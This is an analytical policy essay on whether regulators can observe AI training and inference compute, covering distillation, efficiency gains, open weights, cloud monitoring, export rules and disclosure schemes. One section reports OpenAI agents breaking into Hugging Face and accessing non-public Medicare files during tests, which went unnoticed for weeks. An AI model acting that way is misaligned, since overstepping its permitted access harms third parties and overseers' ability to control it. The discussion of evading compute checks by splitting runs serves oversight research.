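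Anthropic says it detected the campaigns from patterns across many questions, because a single question often looked harmless. Thousands of similar questions arrived from accounts that shared payment methods or kept the same timing. Anthropic used internet addresses and other details of the requests to link accounts to each company, and in some cases other firms had noticed the same activity. It found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Banning accounts did not help much, because the resellers who supplied them opened more. One reseller ran over 20,000 accounts at once.

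These claims come from Anthropic, which competes with the three labs it accuses and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. Its post describes the evidence without reproducing it and gives no false-alarm rate. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. It is also unclear how much their models gained from any distillation.

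Even so, training the student model could take little computation. At 2,000 tokens each, the 16.6 million exchanges would yield about 33 billion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter student on that text would take 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which 40 chips could do in ten days. Using the exchanges to set up reinforcement learning, as Anthropic believes some of the companies did, would take more computation.

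The teacher's provider is therefore the company best placed to notice distillation. A regulator could require providers to report suspicious customers, as drug distributors report suspicious orders, and could combine the reports to catch someone who spreads questions over several providers. None of this works if the teacher has open weights, because the distiller can then run the teacher on its own chips and no outside company sees the questions.

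Distillation also helps a model stay below a compute threshold. The Commission's guidelines don't count the computation used to train the teacher. A student trained with 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could learn from a teacher trained with 10<sup>26</sup> and still fall well short of the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, even after adding the computation used to generate the teacher's answers.

### How fast a threshold erodes

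Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less computation. If the amount they need falls by a factor of *r* every year, the time it takes to fall a hundredfold is

years = ln 100 ÷ ln *r*.

Estimates of *r* differ widely. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, covers models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only their first training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives their result as 2.83 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures alongside it: a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3 based on the prices of open models.

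*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many different tests on one scale and estimates a gain of about 6 times a year. Counting only the models that used computation most efficiently for their time raises the figure to 9, with estimates from 3 to 40. The highest numbers come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, the research group where Rahman works. It covers 2023 to 2025, includes gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and suggests 16 to 60 times a year.

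The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and 40 MW to train today. The last column also assumes that chips keep doing 1.6 times more computation per watt each year.

| Yearly fall in computation | Time until 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is enough | Time until 10 MW is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 11 months |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 7 months |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 5 months |
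| 60 times | 1.1 years | 4 months |

A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be about as inconspicuous as a fentanyl laboratory, and AI developers improve their methods every year.

The two fastest rates are probably too high for this purpose. A commenter on the MIRI estimate's original forum post called it an overestimate. Newer developers may tune their models to the tests, and test questions can leak into the training data. Many newer models also "reason" at length before they answer, which shifts some computation from training to use. Distillation could also inflate the rate, since a count of the computation used to train the student omits the teacher's.

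The lower estimates are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could change some of them almost tenfold. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, in which case a developer without that data would not get the full benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the adoption of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between a model's size and its data. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. If the same is true of later improvements, a developer confined to a small hidden site would gain less than the table implies. However, this finding rests partly on extrapolation from smaller experiments.

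A legislature could keep lowering the threshold to match. At the slowest rate in the table, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two years and 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> after four. Anyone training a model on 360 chips for 100 days would then need a licence. The regulator would have many more lawful developers to supervise and far more ordinary buildings to search.

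*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accepts that monitoring must either widen over time or cover a great deal of computing from the start. Pistillo and colleagues would use a threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and would set a procedure for updating it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, likewise propose regular reviews. Reviews can keep the legal threshold up to date, but they do not make smaller sites easier to find.

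### Open weights

People who want last year's capabilities may be able to download an open-weight model instead of training one. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. That is much shorter than the 1.1 years it takes for training to become a hundred times cheaper at the fastest rate above. On a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 19 minutes to download, and a model ten times larger would take about three hours.

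The four-month lag is an average, and a model that catches up on tests may still do worse at practical work. The lag also depends on a few developers' willingness to publish their models. Because these developers train on large clusters, the government of the country where they work could find them and regulate publication through a licence. Other governments could not do this, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

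### Fixed capabilities and a moving frontier

Defenders of compute-based rules can reply that cheaper methods also help the largest developers, who use the savings to build something better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, a little faster than Ansari's estimate. At that rate, even with more efficient chips, the power such a run needs would roughly triple each year. The power needed to reproduce today's best model would meanwhile collapse:

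| Training run | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest run of its time | 200 MW | 625 MW | 1,950 MW |
| A run that matches today's largest, if computation falls 3 times a year | 200 MW | 42 MW | 9 MW |
| The same, if it falls 6 times a year | 200 MW | 21 MW | 2 MW |

Regulators could therefore still observe compliance with a limit on frontier developers after they could no longer observe compliance with a limit on a fixed capability. To keep pace, the law could define the frontier relative to the largest current training runs, for example as any run at least a tenth of their size, instead of using a fixed FLOP threshold.

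Whether that is enough depends on the danger the licence is meant to prevent. The newest models matter most if the worry is that one company's system will outmatch everyone else's defences, and a regulator can see those models. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous when it is two years old and thousands of people can train or download its equal, so a frontier licence would only allow time to prepare for that danger.

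The frontier cannot keep growing at this rate for long either. After four years the largest run would need about 19 gigawatts, more than all 99 sites on Epoch AI's map combined. A strict licensing system might stop this growth sooner. If it held the largest lawful run at today's size, an unlicensed developer could match the licensed ones with about 9 megawatts after two years, even at the slowest rate in the table. The limit might also slow efficiency gains if better methods depend on larger runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests. Nobody has tested what happens to efficiency when the frontier stops growing.

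## Running a trained model

A model affects the world only when someone runs it. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads or writes, a third of what training on that token takes. The 70-billion-parameter model from the last section therefore needs

2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token.

The model fits easily in the memory of a single server with eight H100 chips. The server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

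When generating text, chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. If they reach 10% of their rated speed, instead of the 40% assumed for training, the server can produce about 5,700 tokens a second, enough to answer nearly 300 people at once at 20 tokens a second each.

A large commercial service with 500 million users, each using 10,000 tokens a day (invented figures), would need about 81,000 chips and 113 MW to run the same model, even if demand were spread evenly over the day.

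### How more inference raises capability

A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. The model can reason at length before it replies, or make many attempts and keep the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with extra training:

equivalent training FLOP = actual training FLOP × (increase in inference)<sup>0.7</sup>.

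By this rule, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is about 60 times the European Union's threshold, although the compute actually used in training is a tenth of the threshold. The estimates behind the rule put the exponent between 0.5 and 1, so the equivalent could be between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

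The gain also depends on the task, and is largest where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Many methods stop improving results beyond a certain amount of computation, but Ord notes that this limit was rising quickly. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. Ord was writing when reports suggested that larger initial training runs were no longer bringing worthwhile gains. Developers have built much larger sites since, so training size still matters, but a rule based only on training size doesn't account for what a model can do with more inference.

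Legislators could count inference compute towards the threshold. Ord objects that the threshold is meant to identify dangerous models, whereas this version would depend on how each customer used a model. He suggests a lower training threshold, such as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but accepts that this would be harder to define.

Heavy inference is conspicuous only if someone does a lot of it. A 1,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP. The single server could use 10,000 times as much computation on an answer and still finish in about half an hour, so someone with a few important questions would need nothing larger. A company that wanted a million such answers a day would need about 160,000 chips, but it could spread them over many sites because inference is much easier to divide between locations than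 training.

### Four settings

What a regulator can learn about inference depends on who runs the model and who owns the chips:

| Question | Model served by its developer | Model on rented cloud chips | Open weights on private hardware | Unreleased model used by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What record exists? | Account and usage logs | Bills, power and network readings | None outside the owner's premises | The developer's own logs |
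| Can a regulator find the activity from outside? | Yes, the service advertises | Only the cloud company's building | No | Only the building |
| Can it identify who is responsible? | The developer, yes; users, through their accounts | Usually, from customer records | No | Yes, if it knows who uses the site |
| Can it measure the scale? | Yes, in tokens | Yes, in hours of chip use | No | Only with the developer's logs |
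| Does it learn in time? | If someone reads the logs soon enough | Possibly, for large customers | Rarely | Only if the developer looks and reports |
| Can it stop the activity? | Yes | Yes, through the cloud company | Only by seizing the hardware | Yes, once it knows |

### Models served by their developers

A company that sells access to a model has to attract customers, as a bank does, so a regulator can open an account and test the model.

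The company also knows a lot about its users. *Beyond Training* reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service. All four count the tokens in each request and can link requests to an account. They also count reasoning tokens separately, so they could tell a regulator which customers use unusually large amounts of reasoning.

An account does not always identify a person, as the thousands of fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation case show. Providers may also keep logs only briefly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content from them. Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models.

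*Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference, and finds that 15 already have a working commercial basis. But it rates none of the 20 as adequate against a company or agency running models with the resources of a state. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

### Rented chips

A customer who rents chips can run any model on them, and the cloud company normally cannot see which. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what these companies record and how easily a customer could falsify it:

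| Record | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Who is renting | Often |
| Type of chips and hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Whether the work looks like training or inference | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| Code, data and model | What the customer is doing | Cloud companies do not normally inspect these |

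If a customer rents the eight-chip server for 30 days, it could do about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP at its full rated speed, a five-hundredth of the European Union's threshold. The bill alone is therefore enough to rule out a large training run. But in the same month the server could generate about 15 billion tokens with an open-weight model, and the bill would not show whether they were replies to shoppers or code for a cyberattack.

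Heim and colleagues would concentrate on the few customers who rent enough chips for frontier work. A cloud company could check who really owns and controls them, as banks do with risky clients. These checks could expose a large unlicensed developer using a false name, but they would not cover a customer with one server.

Extending the checks to everyone would bring many more false alarms. Researchers have built classifiers that distinguish ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy, mostly on work the researchers ran themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

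Wider checks would also intrude more on privacy. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could receive general usage figures on request, while the cloud company keeps the details confidential unless an investigation requires them. *Beyond Training* points out that monitoring inference is more sensitive than monitoring training, because a record of individual requests can reveal what people ask.

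With a technique called confidential computing, customers may eventually be able to prove which model they ran without showing it to the cloud company. The model runs in a protected part of the chip that releases only agreed facts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that the newest chips already allow some such checks, but that a state could probably defeat them. It also warns that a developer can avoid some hardware checks by renting chips abroad.

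Cloud companies can close a customer's account immediately, but they cannot block a particular model unless they inspect what the customer is running. A customer who loses an account can still buy a server and run the model on it.

### Private hardware

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own server deals with neither the developer nor a cloud company. The server, like a television receiver, is hard to detect from outside. It draws 10 kilowatts, and even a 100-kilowatt load is hard to pick out in electricity records.

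The best remaining lead is the seller's record of the server sale, if there is one, but it shows only that the buyer owns chips. A regulator would usually learn how he used them from the consequences, such as a complaint from someone he had harmed. The model's safeguards may not help, since *Beyond Training* finds that fine-tuning can remove them.

Ord expects inference scaling to make open-weight models less useful and less dangerous, because each user has to pay for the extra computation. This would limit someone who wanted to run thousands of copies, but not someone who could wait half an hour for an answer.

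### Unreleased models inside a company

A developer can also run a model that it has not released, for example to test it or help train another. Customers don't see such a model, so they can't complain about it. Satellites may show the building, and a power meter might distinguish inference from training, but neither can show whether the model is being used internally or to serve customers.

Internal inference can make later models more capable. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer lets a model compute for a long time, trains a new version to reach the same results directly, and repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It called its model thousands of times to search for each move, then trained the model to predict what the search had found. Nearly all the computation in such a cycle could be inference, so a regulator watching for long training runs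 might miss it. The method is harder to apply in fields where, unlike in Go, a computer cannot check the results.

*Beyond Training* reports that the European Union's AI Act covers internal use with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties apply to inference. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer with its own data centres should not escape the checks on cloud customers by calling its use internal. However, the developer would then be checking itself.

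### How long discovery took in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI show that even a developer may be slow to notice what its unreleased models have done. Both involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Its monitoring systems had raised alerts about earlier activity by agents on 27 June and 5 July. After the June alert, staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

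The other incident took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
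| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

OpenAI found the Medicare incident only because the Hugging Face break-in led it to review older records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not sent the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 chips to search some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips would draw about 10 MW, as much as the smallest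 data centre that satellites can reliably find.

A regulator watching from outside would have had little chance of noticing either incident sooner, because OpenAI's buildings and power use would have looked normal. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so victims can provide leads. But they can do so only after the harm has begun and only if they detect it, which Australia's government had not done. Logs kept for 30 days, the default for OpenAI's customer logs, would also have expired before the 54th day.

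Prompt detection may be possible despite the delays. OpenAI had records of what its agents did but had not searched them for this kind of behaviour. It has since begun monitoring models in real time during tests, and Kwon said this had allowed it to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is a single case, reported by the company itself. A regulator could still require such monitoring and prompt reporting as a condition of a developer's licence. An unlicensed developer would have no such duty, and little reason to report an incident that would reveal its existence.

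## Laws that make AI computing visible

No country appears to require a licence to train a frontier AI model. China regulates public release instead, requiring companies to file many AI services with the authorities and pass a security assessment first. The European Union and California make developers report certain facts about their models, and New York will do so from January 2027, but none of them requires permission to start training. The closest thing to an entry limit is an American export rule from November 2026, under which a data centre abroad may need a licence to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

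### What developers must report

| Law | Who reports | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of knowing that they will | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | On releasing a model, and within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | $1 million per violation, only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
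| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above California's thresholds for computation and revenue | Within 72 hours of a safety incident, among other duties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US executive order of October 2023, in force until January 2025 | Developers training or planning a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and owners of very large clusters | Before and during training | $10,000 and a year in prison |

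Of the laws now in force, only the EU's gives a government early notice of a training run. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they will usually know before training starts that a model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Even a developer who claimed to have found out only on passing the threshold would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks. A 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP passes 10<sup>25</sup> on the tenth day, so the notice would be due by day 24.

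Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, test their models, fine them and order them to withdraw a model from the market. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion, which might be enough to deter it. A new company with no revenue would owe at most €15 million.

If a provider says nothing, the Commission can classify the model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It could estimate the training computation from the model's size and data, or hear from an employee, whom EU law protects from retaliation. This is much easier once the model is on sale in Europe, because the provider then has to tell customers that it exists. The Commission would have little to examine if a company trained a model and didn't release it, and satellites could miss a training run that barely passed the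 threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a model, but not to give notice of a training run. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer that never searches its logs can avoid the deadline. A $1 million fine is also too small to deter a developer whose model is worth more than that to it. If a developer reports nothing, California's best chance of finding out is probably that an employee comes forward, since the law protects some whistleblowers, or that the developer releases the model.

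New York's law largely follows California's but also requires large developers to register with the state. The register will identify these developers, but companies with revenue above $500 million are usually easy to find without it.

The 2023 order came closest to a search for unreported training. Developers had to report their training plans, and anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and capacity, so officials could look for clusters that matched no developer's report. However, the cluster threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or about 100,000 of the chips assumed earlier. A developer needs only 29,000 of them to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, so it could have left the run unreported and used a cluster too small for its owner to have to report. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly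 reports, but President Trump revoked the order before the department had finished the rule.

### Whether California can check what it is told

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

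The second half of this arrangement is unfinished. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks must be and how to prioritize incident reports. One contributor to the report now works for the state office that receives those incident reports, and another works for Anthropic, which has to comply with the law, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

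Better evaluation would help California catch a company that exaggerates its safety testing, but it would do little to find a company that files nothing, because evaluators need a model or a document to start from.

### The American rule on remote access

Despite American export controls on advanced AI chips, Chinese companies could rent time on the chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to close this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

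Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in certain countries. These are Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores

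1,000 × 16 = 16,000,

so the limit equals

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the same figure from TechCrunch for Nvidia's H100 and H200.

In 100 days, 750 such chips could complete about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold. They would need more than ten years to reach California's threshold. The rule sets a low limit partly because it covers running models as well as training them. By the estimates in the last section, 750 chips could serve the 70-billion-parameter model to about 27,000 people at once. They would draw only about 1 MW, so satellites would be little help in finding them.

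BIS relies on the chips' sellers instead. Suppose an American company wants to sell servers to a data centre in Malaysia. According to National Law Review (2026), BIS expects the seller to obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the seller must resolve this warning sign before shipping. If it ships without doing so, BIS will presume that it knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A seller cannot protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" also includes awareness of a high probability of such use (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

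The rule also anticipates several ways of getting round it:

- **Several sites.** BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole.
- **Intermediaries.** A Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese one counts as if it were Chinese.
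- **Later changes.** If a data centre takes on such customers after it has received the chips, it needs a licence itself, even if it bought them second-hand.

Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". This requirement resembles a licence to provide computing, but BIS applies it according to the customer's nationality. The remote-access limit would not apply to an American company that rented 100,000 chips in the same building to train a frontier model.

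The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. The supplier has to file details of the customer and of its own checks. But a data centre's owner could struggle to tell whether a customer is running only recommender systems. Katten adds that the exemption seems to contradict the rule's introduction, under which operators who serve recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

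### Objections to the rule

BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. It had previously advised that its regulations do not cover renting out computing, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that BIS still did not consider cloud services to be exports in January 2026, and describes a bill that would give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. A company challenging the rule in court could use this history as evidence that BIS lacks the authority.

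The government also disagreed internally. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Enforcement may be weak if BIS, which has to enforce the rule, did not want it.

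Another objection concerns BIS's new position that its 2023 rules already prohibited some exports of chips for renting to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls this retroactive, since many companies had understood such rentals to be legal, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of past deployments contestable. WilmerHale reports a narrower version, in which the older requirement applies when a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing. Under either version, a data centre that applies for a licence by February may be admitting to an earlier violation. Some operators may therefore decide not to apply, which would make them less visible to BIS than before.

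The enforcement plan is also vague. BIS now requires licences for most chip imports into Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it has not published evidence for each country or explained how it will measure success, according to *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) in Bureaucracy Times, a little-known outlet. BIS threatens trade restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion, but it generally needs the host government's cooperation to inspect a foreign data centre. China's foreign ministry has called the rule "economic coercion", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, and Chinese officials are unlikely to help BIS trace who owns a customer.

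Penalties under American export law include prison for deliberate violations and civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. An illegal sale of 750 chips at $30,000 each could bring a fine of $45 million. Losing access to new American chips might be worse for a foreign data centre.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Countries where the chips are located could supply some of the missing information. On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that the government was still considering a law. The duty was not yet in force at the end of November. The government expects to introduce a data-centre bill in parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not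 all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

Johari was mainly concerned about re-export. He said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later sent them abroad, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Officials could find such cases by comparing chip imports with electricity use. A site that had imported 10,000 of the chips assumed earlier would draw about 14 MW if all of them were running. If it drew only 4 MW, about 7,000 might be missing.

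The chips might also be idle, awaiting installation or more efficient. In *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, Tom's Hardware calls it virtually impossible to work out the number of chips from power use alone and warns that the lack of physical audits could undermine the plan. If Malaysia did send inspectors, they could still use electricity figures to decide which sites to visit first.

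A larger gap in the plan is that a count of chips does not show who uses them. The ministry had no details of the data centres' Chinese customers when Johari answered questions later in November, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). An analyst in the article said that operators had never had to disclose their customers and had mostly promised them confidentiality. Companies that provide only the building and power may not know who the final users are. The disclosure duty would also cover only chips under American export controls, so a data centre full of Chinese-made chips would have nothing to declare.

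The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, may have shown officials how little they knew. American officials suspect it of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China, while the company says it takes its export-control duties extremely seriously. On 12 November Johari said he had no plans to investigate its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Within two weeks he said agencies were checking the company, and referred questions about a police investigation to another minister.

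### Chip registers and location checks

A register of chips would track each one after its first sale, unlike Malaysia's import figures. Global News reports on a US Senate proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips this way. BIS already collects some of the information a register would need. When a company headquartered in the US receives chips in one of the five countries without a licence, the supplier must report the product, quantity, buyer and parent company every month. But these reports cover only the delivery, not what happens to the chips afterwards.

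The register would have to be extremely accurate to rule out a hidden frontier run. A 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs 29,000 chips, only 0.14% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's data. If the register failed to track that share, the untracked chips might be enough for a run. It could be less accurate and still expose a particular smuggler, since a dealer who bought 5,000 chips and could produce only 1,000 would have to account for the other 4,000.

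Location checks would catch chips that had moved without a record. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending its challenge. At 300 km per millisecond, there and back, the chip is no more than

300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. The nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A slower reply would prove nothing, because ordinary network delays could explain it.

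Location checks cannot detect remote access, so a chip in Malaysia would pass them even if a Chinese company were renting it. The remote-access rule's customer checks, meanwhile, reveal little about chips stolen from the building. To prevent both problems, a regulator would need to know where the chips were and who was renting them.

### Runs split between cloud companies

Customer checks also work less well when a customer rents from several cloud companies. If a developer split a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP equally among five companies, each would supply 5,800 chips and see a job of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a fifth of California's threshold. The American rule counts linked data centres together, but separate companies may not know that a customer has linked their sites.

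A government could detect this by making every cloud company report its large customers to one office, which would add up each customer's chips. If the reporting threshold were 750 chips, the five reports would reveal all 29,000. The developer would need at least 39 suppliers to stay below the threshold with each, and splitting the work so finely would waste computing power.

The developer could more easily rent under 39 names, so the office would have to find out who really owned each customer. Payment records might help. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting 750 chips for 100 days costs $3.6 million, and the office would have reason to investigate if 39 little-known companies each spent that much in the same months. Many honest companies also use several suppliers, to get better prices or avoid breakdowns, so a high total would be a reason to ask what the customer was doing. The office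 would still need power readings or the customer's records to tell training from inference.

A chip register could cover developers that own their chips, if it recorded which companies belonged to the same owner.

### Publishing how companies use their computing

The largest developers are easy to find, but outsiders cannot see what share of their computing goes into building better models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that these companies publish this share, so that others could check whether the companies were keeping to an agreed slowdown.

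Each company would log every job, including the chips and hours it used and details such as the user, model and data. The company would then sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not. Work that improves both capability and safety would count as capability work. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would verify them.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company that is not slowing down spends 66% of its computing on capability work, including customer use that it later trains on. Under a slowdown this falls to 20%, and customers get 51%. The company does not have to switch off any chips, so its buildings and electricity bills might look the same before and after, and only the logs would show the change.

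The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 jobs from the non-capability group, which it would choose at random in proportion to the computing they used. If 10% of that group's computing were really capability work, the chance of including at least one such job would be

1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 96%.

If only 2% were, the chance would be about 45%. Readers would then have to recognise the job as capability work, which Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define precisely.

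Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to cheat. They worry most about computing that a company doesn't log and capability work labeled as something harmless. Executives might lie, and staff might deceive their executives. Dean and Larsen believe that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, but this is their own estimate for a system that no company has tried.

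Even a 6% error is a lot of computing for a very large company. If the company had the equivalent of a million H100s and the error applied to all of them, 60,000 chips could be doing work it had not disclosed. Those chips could complete a training run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, which is twice California's threshold. The disclosures would therefore be better evidence of whether a company had cut its capability work by two-thirds than of whether it had stopped.

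Dean and Larsen would start by putting the figures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, then move them as soon as possible to financial filings or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if they could be punished for errors, much as banks have reason to check their quarterly reports.

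## Do the licensing precedents transfer to AI?

The table scores nine activities on the five observability questions, from the viewpoint of the authority that polices each one. The scores are judgements.

| Activity | Find it from outside? | Identify who is responsible? | Measure its size? | Learn in time? | Stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Yes: waste heat and a large site | Yes: the owner applies before building | Yes: electrical output and fuel deliveries | Yes: construction takes years | Yes: the regulator can order a shutdown |
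| Nuclear material | No: enough plutonium for a bomb fills less than half a litre | Partly: only for declared stocks | Partly: large plants cannot balance their books exactly | Partly: a loss can go unnoticed for months | Partly: the IAEA needs governments to act |
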